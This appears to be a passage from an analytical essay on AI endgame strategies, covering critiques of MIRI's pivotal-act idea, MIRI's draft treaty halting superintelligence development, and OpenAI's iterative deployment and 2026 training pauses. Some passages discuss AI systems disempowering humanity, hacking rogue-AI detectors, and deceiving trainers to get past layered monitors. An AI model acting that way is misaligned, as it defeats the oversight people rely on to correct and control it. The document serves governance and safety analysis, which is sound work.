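Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, objects to one version of the idea, in which a developer uses safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) argues that the intention does harm long before anyone can carry it out. The developer has to recruit people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions then refuse to cooperate with the developer, and team members begin to distrust each other as the team grows. Departing staff spread word of the plan, and rivals who fear for their property and safety race harder. If the team obtains a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before someone intervenes.

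Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first safe project must therefore stop the others itself. In his view, a company will probably develop surprising capabilities well before AGI, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders can then help to regulate. Critch also wants humanity to be able to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI developers to do the planning.

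Some commenters replied that supporters of pivotal acts hold their view because they expect institutions to ignore the evidence, not because they've made a mistake in logic. The commenters added that telling these supporters the job belongs to the United Nations gives them nothing to do. Another commenter said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and the reverse, but that any realistic strategy needs some of both. These supporters may be right about politics, but that doesn't answer Critch's point about harm. If the intention to carry out a pivotal act makes rivals race, it shortens the lead that the act requires.

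In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) proposes that many actors bring about the change together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which states and companies each build part of a far more secure internet, with devices that shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. He doesn't promise that they could coordinate well enough, but he thinks the attempt would be safer than a single developer's plan because it could proceed piece by piece.

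Yudkowsky asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen an alarming example of his own because vagueness can make a proposal sound harmless. Another commenter suspected that any system complex enough to recognise rogue AI would also be complex enough for the AI to hack. A third, on the Alignment Forum copy of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, worried that people who think a pivotal act is necessary were already afraid to say so, and wanted them to be free to debate scenarios and probabilities openly.

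Yudkowsky's questions are fair, but they also apply to many pivotal acts. An immune system has to keep running for as long as anyone could build a rogue AI, so it is a form of indefinite management. A lone developer who disabled the world's AI hardware would also have to stop people from making more. Unless the act also leads to a lasting solution, somebody has to keep enforcing it.

### Whether any single act is needed

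The alignment researcher Paul Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm and agrees that AI systems might suddenly disempower humanity. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI could lower the risk in several ways at once, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up resources that a hostile AI could otherwise have used to grow.

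Christiano also objects that a developer with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He admits that restricting AI through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is.

Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. If it improves gradually, people will have many useful systems before any system can overpower them, and a single project is less likely to get far enough ahead to act alone. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* observes that the sharp gain Yudkowsky expected has not come, although developers already use AI heavily in their own research. One commenter was unsurprised, because people still have to supervise that research and the systems can't yet evaluate themselves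 for long. The lack of a sharp gain so far favours Christiano's view, but one could still come once people are no longer involved in the research.

They also disagree about whether humans could check an AI's plan before approving it. Christiano says that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A commenter in the 2026 debate conceded that people might in principle understand a complicated design, but thought this could take months or years, possibly longer than they had.

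Another critic calls the concept a wrong-way reduction, which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. The critic argues that people stop asking how to reduce the risk and start inventing heroic interventions, and invites readers to name any pivotal act from the past three billion years. The critic compares this with nuclear power stations, which heroic firefighters may one day save, but which are safe mainly because engineers add protection at many points so that failures don't spread.

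A defender replied that AGI is a new kind of event, so the lack of precedents shows little, and that someone following a general rule against heroic solutions would have no warning when they met an exception. The defender also argued that concrete plans reveal a difficulty that already exists, whereas vague plans feel hopeful because nobody has had to face their trade-offs. The critic accepted that it is worth asking what safe end a plan implies, even if the answer turns out to be a long series of small improvements.

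### Whether the act would buy enough time, and whom to trust with it

Even if a limited AI stops every rival project, the people in charge may still feel pressure from one another to launch a fully autonomous successor quickly. In one thought experiment, the UN Security Council authorises the limited AI and a worldwide electorate chooses the successor's goals. The voters have little time to study the options, and one set of goals has a flaw that nobody has noticed. If voters choose it, people live long and pleasant lives, but their numbers slowly dwindle and humanity dies out after a few dozen generations.

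This argument challenges the stable period in MIRI's chain, because the winners could still fight among themselves after removing their rivals. An act that buys so little time can still be pivotal, since an act qualifies if it drastically raises the chance of a win. Uploading helps if the pressure comes from people outside, because the uploads could fit more than eight centuries of study into a month. It wouldn't help if the uploads themselves were quarrelling, because their conflict would speed up too.

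Someone also has to judge when to act. MIRI wanted everyone in the project's chain of command to understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is. It wanted non-technical managers not to interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project, and members to have enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good to them. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, from November of that year, warns that people are slow to give up obsolete methods, citing the Italian general Luigi Cadorna, who lost hundreds of thousands of men in futile frontal assaults during the First World War.

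A MIRI staff member nevertheless later recommended that frontier developers aim for a pivotal act, whichever was easiest to align. A critic objected that humanity might need such an act and these developers might still be unfit to attempt it. The act would take exceptional judgement, and the critic thought they had shown poor judgement by advancing AI in the first place. MIRI's conditions answer this objection in theory but not in practice, because a project with poor judgement is also likely to misjudge whether it meets them. MIRI turned to policy in 2023 and later asked governments to halt all such projects.

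## MIRI's halt treaty: a ban without a fixed end

In 2023 MIRI stopped relying on a technical project to end the acute risk period and turned to governments. Until then, it had placed more hope in using aligned AI to stop dangerous AI from spreading, because it knew how hard an international agreement would be. MIRI's 2024 strategy update gives two reasons for the change.

One was that MIRI had lost hope in the 2017 research push, which Soares said in December 2020 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected. They now thought it more plausible that developers could, with few or no new ideas, build an AGI capable of destroying the world.

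The other was the public's reaction. Yudkowsky wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI's chief executive, who was one of the guests, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

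MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. Its goal had changed less than its methods, since in the update it still hoped for a "megaproject" that would end the acute risk period.

Some readers of the update thought MIRI had given up on research too early. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Another reader defended the new strategy but admitted that it assumed nobody would solve alignment in time. Without that assumption, this reader would have been much less keen on government intervention.

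### What would end the halt

MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity's "justified confidence about its understanding of relevant phenomena has drastically changed", and until people can keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. This condition includes no test for when people know enough. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that reaching the necessary understanding could take decades. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. On these estimates, AGI could arrive long before people understand enough to build it safely.

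MIRI also foresaw that regulators would have trouble telling when it was safe to resume. To address this, Soares suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on enhancing or uploading human minds instead, in keeping with his and Yudkowsky's view that people should become smarter before they attempt alignment. He argued that this route carries far lower risks and that officials could more easily recognise success. The halt would then last until a definite event, but would have no set end date.

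If governments won't agree to a halt, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", which Barnett and Scher define as the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. Governments would learn where the chips are, gain the power to shut down a dangerous project and prepare for emergencies, but development would continue for the time being. Someone who expected to manage AI risk forever would have even more reason to want an off switch than someone who expected the risk to end, so MIRI's support for it is weak evidence that MIRI expects an end. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the off switch and the halt together.

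The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries an early version of the treaty. A footnote to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises governments against merely keeping the option to stop later, because the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. Delay could also make the treaty harder to enforce, because once someone has trained a dangerous system, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as what they train next.

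### The draft agreement, clause by clause

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join. In July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference.

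The preamble calls for preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions could change. The prohibition itself, in Article I, has no such qualification. The table lists the other clauses relevant to how long the ban would last. An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Subject | Rule | Which regime it fits |
|---|---|---|
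| Training | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP; a ban above 10^24 | Either |
| Further training of existing models | A ban above 10^23 FLOP | Either |
| Chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go into declared, monitored facilities | Either, slightly better a temporary one |
| Research | Controls or bans on work that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | A long one |
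| Amendment | Consensus of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China | A long one |
| Review | A conference every three years | Either |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | Either |
| Duration | Unlimited | A permanent one on its face |

The chip limit makes the training ban harder to evade. At a realistic but optimistic speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training must be monitored, and two years to perform 10^24, the level at which it is banned. A small group with undeclared chips could therefore reach the first level but would struggle to reach the second. Developers had already passed the banned level by 2025, when training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

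The treaty has a separate limit on further training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but they can try to stop large changes to them. Copies of these models will not disappear, so the limit has to stay for as long as such changes would be dangerous.

Owners may keep their chips and go on running existing AI models on them. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country that broke the agreement would need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of today's AI were worth having less warning of a violation. Their choice also makes it easier to resume development, which is weak evidence that they expect the halt to end. But someone who wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence might also let owners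 keep the chips for the same benefits.

The amendment rule makes it hard to end the halt early. If the United States wanted to lift it and China did not, it would continue. The earlier version on the book's website had a council of fifteen that decided most questions by majority, whereas Scher and colleagues want consensus, to make the agreement harder to weaken under short-term pressure. The halt is easier to loosen, because a technical body can change the FLOP limits and exempt particular projects without a formal amendment, though either country can veto its decisions. Development could therefore resume in steps while the text still prohibited superintelligence.

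A treaty can have regular reviews and no end date. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, meet every five years to review it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Scher and colleagues chose a three-year interval for the halt treaty's reviews because AI changes quickly.

A country that withdrew from the treaty would still be subject to the ban. During its 12-month notice period, it would have to surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Both a temporary and a permanent halt would need this protection against a member that loses patience.

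The "unlimited duration" in Article XV is weaker evidence of permanence than it seems. Scher and colleagues took the wording from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and treaties often have no expiry date but can still end. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union was also of unlimited duration, and the United States left it in 2019.

The clearest evidence that the authors expect an end lies outside the articles. They write that the agreement should persist until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and suggest four conditions for lifting it:

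- a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

Governments might add their own conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. An appendix describes a hypothetical sequence of six stages in which the world uses the halt to solve these problems and then builds superintelligence safely. Even the last stage keeps the mechanisms for safety and coordination, so some management would continue after the halt.

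The suggested conditions do not include making people smarter, although that is the way out Soares and Yudkowsky favour. The research rules might even obstruct it, because Scher and colleagues would allow the coalition to restrict connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Uploading a human brain would probably require such maps.

### How a fixed limit wears away

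Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it. They propose limiting computation instead. This limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach the same capability with less computation.

Suppose that algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year and the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP. After *t* years, a developer who obeys the limit can build what would have taken

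10^24 × *g*^*t* FLOP

at the start. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from past progress that *g* is about 3. The limit then permits after about 2.1 years what 10^25 FLOP permitted at the beginning, since 3^2.1 is about 10. If *g* were 6, this would take about 1.3 years. With *g* at 3, it takes about 4.2 years to reach what 10^26 FLOP permitted, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. By then a run of 10^22 FLOP, just small enough to escape monitoring, would achieve what the ban was originally meant to stop at 10^24.

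The limit on chips weakens in the same way. After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work that had once required sixteen. Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which past averages don't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7 on its own. A completely different way of building AI might need far less computing power from the start.

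These calculations assume that progress continues at its old pace under the agreement. Progress might slow, because researchers also use large amounts of computing power to test new algorithms, and the agreement would restrict that. But a halt meant to last for decades cannot depend on that slowdown.

The coalition could respond by lowering the limits, which the draft lets its technical body propose, but that would not be enough on its own. To offset ten years of threefold annual progress, the coalition would have to cut the limit by a factor of about 59,000, to roughly 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about 18 minutes. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

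MIRI therefore proposes banning some research as well, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips. Each country would need an agency to enforce the ban. Inspectors could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and track where they are now employed. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would still be allowed. MIRI writes that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that it doesn't relish doing so.

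The research ban is better evidence of the halt's expected length than the other clauses are. For a two-year pause, governments could set a low limit at the start and accept some erosion, and they would have little reason to supervise a whole scientific field. The ban makes sense if the halt may last much longer, but it doesn't show whether the halt is meant to end.

The consensus rule weakens the ban because either the United States or China can block a lasting reduction in a limit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower a limit at once, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the two countries disagree for a year while algorithms improve threefold, the unchanged limit becomes three times as permissive.

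### Whether the treaty has an exit plan

When MIRI announced the draft, some critics complained online that it had no exit plan. They preferred a rival proposal called Plan A, in which governments also bring AI development under control but then let it continue slowly. Developers would build the most powerful systems they could confidently control, and would use those systems for safety research.

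A defender of the draft answered that Plan A had no better exit. The agreement would create a body that could change the rules and allow development to resume once someone produced a credible safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The defender thought any more specific plan would be guesswork and that people who knew more should decide later.

A supporter of Plan A replied that if the body started to approve new systems, the world would be back in Plan A, and the halt would have slowed safety research on today's kind of AI in the meantime. The supporter thought it fair to call this the lack of a good exit plan.

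The two sides meant different things by an exit plan. The draft has a procedure for lifting the halt but gives no particular reason to expect that researchers will learn what they need while it lasts. One suggested condition for lifting it is a long record of success in alignment, which researchers would have to build mostly on fairly weak systems during the halt. Yet Scher and colleagues argue that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in far more capable systems, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, success with weak systems would not prove much. The technical body could exempt some large training runs for safety evaluations, but each exemption would bring back part of the danger.

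Plan A avoids this problem only if people can control systems that are capable enough to help. Scher and colleagues consider relying on that an irresponsible gamble. They doubt that early AGIs will be aligned or controllable, and they expect systems capable of solving the hardest problems to be even more dangerous. This disagreement matters more than the wording of any clause, because whether people trust controlled AI to do the research determines whether they see decades without it as wasted or see Plan A as a slower version of the race.

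The supporter of Plan A also feared that a long halt would collapse, and reported that it often did in war games. If the agreement had a 3% chance of failing each year, it would have an 86% chance of lasting five years but only a 40% chance of lasting thirty. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt may not last as long as it should. They write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. They recommend preparing for a long halt because governments can shorten it if alignment turns out to be easier than expected.

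The fullest treatment of the question is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on computation, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Finke found that no comparable treaty on nuclear or biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer or the climate listed criteria for deciding that its purpose had been achieved. The treaties mainly dealt with members that wanted to leave before then.

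Finke then compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. A good condition should track the danger, be easy to verify, leave states enough freedom and have worked before, but these aims conflict. A fixed end date is clear but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the wait preparing to race when the limit expires. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much better but is harder to measure. For example, one group of developers hardened a model against misuse, and in 3,000 hours of attacks no tester broke it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

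A long period without AI accidents wouldn't be a reliable test for lifting the limit either. Systems under the limit might be safe even if stronger ones were not, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

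Both proposals leave the exact conditions for lifting the halt to people who will know more, but they differ in what happens if those people fail to agree. MIRI's halt would continue, while Finke's would end after seven years at most. MIRI's rule is safer if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes. More governments may sign Finke's, since a rival's veto could not bind them for an unknown number of decades. But the time limit gives a country that wants to resume a reason to obstruct the talks and wait.

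They also disagree about withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice instead of twelve, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke assumes members might have no reliable way to stop that outsider, while Scher and colleagues assume the coalition would stop it, by force if necessary, and would use the longer notice to disarm the departing country.

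### Political will and the danger of lock-in

The most obvious objection to the draft is that no major government wants it, as Scher and colleagues still acknowledged when the proposal appeared in the 2026 proceedings. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement argues that governments often lack the will for a policy until that suddenly changes. A near-disaster, a popular movement or better-informed politicians could quickly create that will. Until then, the United States and China could take easier steps, such as tracking chips, opening secure communication lines and telling each other about large training runs.

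This reply is reasonable about politics, but the plan also depends on timing. Chips spread, algorithms improve and governments may build secret data centres, so a halt that would work today might not work by the time a crisis makes it popular. Going ahead with fewer countries would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

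Another objection is that the powers needed for the halt could support a dictatorship. Governments would gather AI chips in known places, watch what people do with them and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk but consider it much greater without a halt. They argue that if a company succeeded in aligning a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the risk from the halt itself through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

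Six months earlier, however, Barnett and Scher had given the off switch and halt a "mid" rating for the danger of a harmful permanent order, the same rating they gave a world of light regulation similar to today's. They rated the danger "high" only for a project in which the American government races for control of AI. The claim that a halt lowers the danger is consistent with these ratings if light regulation is likely to give way to such a race. Barnett and Scher do think light regulation is unstable, but the claim then depends on that forecast.

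The danger also grows with the length of the halt, because officials have more time to find other uses for their powers. The consensus rule could make this worse. It lets a cautious government stop a reckless one from lifting the halt too early, but it also lets a government that has come to value the surveillance keep the halt in place after the danger from AI has passed.

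## OpenAI's iterative deployment: safety as a series of releases

OpenAI and MIRI agree that nobody yet understands advanced AI well enough to be sure of controlling it. MIRI wants developers to stop until somebody does, while OpenAI expects to gain that understanding by building a system, letting people use it, studying what goes wrong and building the next one.

OpenAI hasn't always described its work as an open-ended series of releases. Its early promises included an end point, and one of its research programmes had a deadline.

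### From a finish line to a series

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI feared that "late-stage AGI development" would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

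A race has a late stage only if it has an end. If the first AGI is one system among many, a rival's success is no reason to stop, since both companies will have another model to build. The Charter's promise to stop competing therefore fits a strategy that expects one decisive achievement. But it doesn't describe a decisive exit from risk, because the Charter doesn't claim that the danger is over once a careful project has built AGI. The promise also had uses unrelated to any endgame, since it could reassure rivals and attract recruits, and it required nothing of OpenAI until a rival pulled ahead.

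OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles without the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. That may overstate the change, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact. Euronews also quotes a blog post in which Altman explains why he plays down AGI. He compares it to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and concludes that nobody should have the ring. That conclusion conflicts with the idea of a pivotal act by a single project, which would require someone to control AGI.

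OpenAI released its 2019 language model, GPT-2, in stages. It first showed some news outlets a demonstration and published only a small version. Over nine months it released larger versions, ending with the full model, which was about twelve times as large as the first. Many academic researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

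Releasing GPT-2 in stages delayed, but did not avoid, the irreversible step of publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. From GPT-3 onward, OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models private and let customers use the models over the internet. This made each release less risky, because OpenAI could withdraw a model that caused trouble.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, already described the first AGI as a point on a continuum. OpenAI hoped that deploying weaker versions first would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, the kind MIRI's 2017 plan prepares for. A gradual transition would also give people time to adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low.

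The 2023 essay nevertheless describes a transition with final stages. OpenAI thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development might change the world surprisingly fast, and it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly. It wanted AGI projects to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments, and thought the most advanced projects might have to limit how fast their use of computing power grew. It called the transition to a world with superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history. A transition can be completed, so the essay's view is closer to managing AI risk temporarily than to managing it forever.

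In the same essay, OpenAI promises to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if releases begin to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race. This is a condition for changing the method and doesn't describe an end to the danger. The matching passage in the 2025 statement is softer, with more emphasis on finding some form of release than on changing the approach. OpenAI accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, and says it would then work hard to reduce the risks so that people could still have the benefits. It might restrict the model to trusted users, or release only the tools that the model had produced.

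OpenAI came closest to naming an end to AI risk in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it at large scale to do the remaining work. Under this plan, all safety work before mid-2027 would have managed one danger, misaligned AI, only until research ended it.

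The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised 20%. These events don't show that OpenAI had stopped believing in a solution by 2027, because a company short of computing power will find such a promise hard to keep whatever it believes, and a team that loses both its leaders may not survive anyway. Neither the 2025 statement nor Altman's 2026 principles set a new date, which is stronger evidence of a change in belief.

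### Why a series might be safe

OpenAI's 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, contrasts two ways AI could develop. If progress is discontinuous, AI goes suddenly from solving toy problems to changing everything. Developers can then learn little from today's systems about the one that matters, and can only rehearse for it. If progress is continuous, each system is similar enough to the next that developers can learn from it how to make the next one safe. Releasing models then helps safety, because developers see how people misuse them and society has time to adjust. Google DeepMind also plans on the assumption that progress is roughly continuous.

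The conclusion needs more than continuity. Four things have to be true:

1. The steps are small. Smooth progress isn't enough, because a developer that releases rarely can take a large step along a smooth curve.
2. Failures are visible. Somebody has to notice what went wrong, and soon enough to do something about it.
3. The harm is recoverable. Nobody learns from a release that destroys civilisation.
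4. Lessons carry over. A repair to one model has to help with the next, which may work differently.

OpenAI openly states only the first and hedges the last. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It looks for alignment methods that improve as models become more capable, such as using a model's reasoning to make it follow safety rules. It admits nobody has proved that such methods will work on superintelligence.

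The survival arithmetic for years of risk also applies to releases. Suppose the first release has a chance *p* of causing irrecoverable harm. With each new release, greater capability multiplies the risk by *g*, and what developers have learned multiplies it by *s*, a number below one. The risk of release number *n* is then

*p* × (*g* × *s*)^(*n* − 1).

If *g* × *s* is below one, the risks of an endless series add up to *p* / (1 − *g* × *s*). For example, the first release might carry a risk of 0.1%, and learning might halve the risk with each new release. If greater capability also raises the risk by 60% each time, *g* × *s* is 0.8 and the total is 0.5%. If it raises the risk by 120%, *g* × *s* is 1.1 and the chance of getting through fifty releases is about 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two cases would be hard to tell apart early on. At the fifth release, the risk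 is 0.04% in the first case and 0.15% in the second, and nobody can measure risks that small.

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that safety progress had to gain on capability progress. Gaining isn't enough if safety starts too far behind. Learning from releases has to reduce danger by more than the releases add, for as long as they continue. The strategy therefore amounts to indefinite management, though OpenAI never uses the term.

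### What the critics dispute

Miles Brundage praised most of OpenAI's 2025 statement but objected to its account of GPT-2 in 2019. He thought that account set a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies acting on them. Otherwise, he said, the rule is to "just keep shipping". He considered this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

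Altman (2026) has since conceded part of the argument, perhaps unintentionally. In *Our principles*, he calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment. This is close to Brundage's account, in which the staged launch foreshadowed iterative deployment. It fits badly with the 2025 statement, which treats GPT-2 as part of an older way of thinking that OpenAI has given up.

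Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof is still valid. Altman judges the worry by how things turned out, but a precaution can be sensible even if nothing bad happens. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about GPT-2, arguing that nobody knew what the model would do in the world and that OpenAI released it gradually to find out while it could still turn the model off.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could keep to this, because some of its systems may differ greatly from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, objected that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has dealt with them. Nolan also points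 out that OpenAI left out "staged deployment", which means trying one model on a small group before widening access. Iterative deployment does not require this, since a developer can learn from each model even if it releases each one to everyone at once.

Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with precautions. He thinks the safety case for it happens to coincide with a very strong business case, and that this may not last. He mainly objects to the premise that AI advances in small steps. He counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model among the plausible jumps so far. He expects the most important jump to come when a model is capable enough to defeat the methods that kept earlier ones safe. That capability would also make the failure more harmful, so the lessons from earlier releases would no longer apply at the point where the harm could not be undone.

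Mowshowitz has a similar worry about OpenAI's layers of defence. A model that can deceive its trainers can probably also deceive its testers and get past its monitors. Four layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10,000 times if their failures were independent, but once in ten if the same skill gets a model past all four. He would count the extra layers as at most one more chance to catch such a model.

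Some failures might also go unnoticed. Mowshowitz expects competition to push people to hand more and more decisions to AI, since a person who no longer contributes anything only slows the system down. Humanity could lose control this way even if every model did what its users wanted, and no single release would stand out as the mistake. He adds that releases have effects beyond what people learn from them. ChatGPT brought OpenAI money and attention and set off a rush of investment across the industry, which leaves everyone less time between steps.

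OpenAI has a good reply to some of this criticism. Laboratory tests never quite match real use, so a developer that refuses to deploy anything will discover the surprises later, with a stronger model. A company can also start by deploying a model to a few employees instead of selling it to the public, monitor their use closely, and stop when something goes wrong. Mowshowitz wants iterative deployment to include finding out when to stop, and OpenAI's argument is compatible with that.

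The reply holds up against the charge of recklessness if the company really does stop, but not against the possibility of a sudden jump, because a small trial is safe only if the model can't do serious damage from inside it. The reply also depends on danger beginning with deployment, but OpenAI's worst incidents in 2026 happened earlier, during training and testing.

### The Preparedness Framework

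OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, to decide how much caution a model needs. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Safeguards for a Critical model must be in place during development as well as before release.

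In February 2026, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. On 7 August it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical, so it slowed development, as the framework required. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It began releasing the model two days later, at first limiting the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

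So a model can reach OpenAI's highest defined level of danger and go on sale within the week. This is consistent with a framework meant to keep a series of releases going safely. A developer preparing for a single decisive system might also grade its models, but it would have less reason to plan for selling one that reached the top grade.

The framework keeps changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a separate document to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. By August the company was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that much of the text dated from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical.

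### Five interruptions in 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back work at least five times in 2026. Most of these interruptions affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table draws on the company's posts and news reports of its later statements.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it did or required before going on |
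|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff use of a model trained for very long tasks | New tests based on the failures, further alignment training, monitoring of whole sessions |
| Two weeks in summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | More secure research environments, wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs first, tested safeguards, more evidence of alignment |
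| 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | No internet access during training, repaired flaws, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| From late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release of this version; more training from the same base model |

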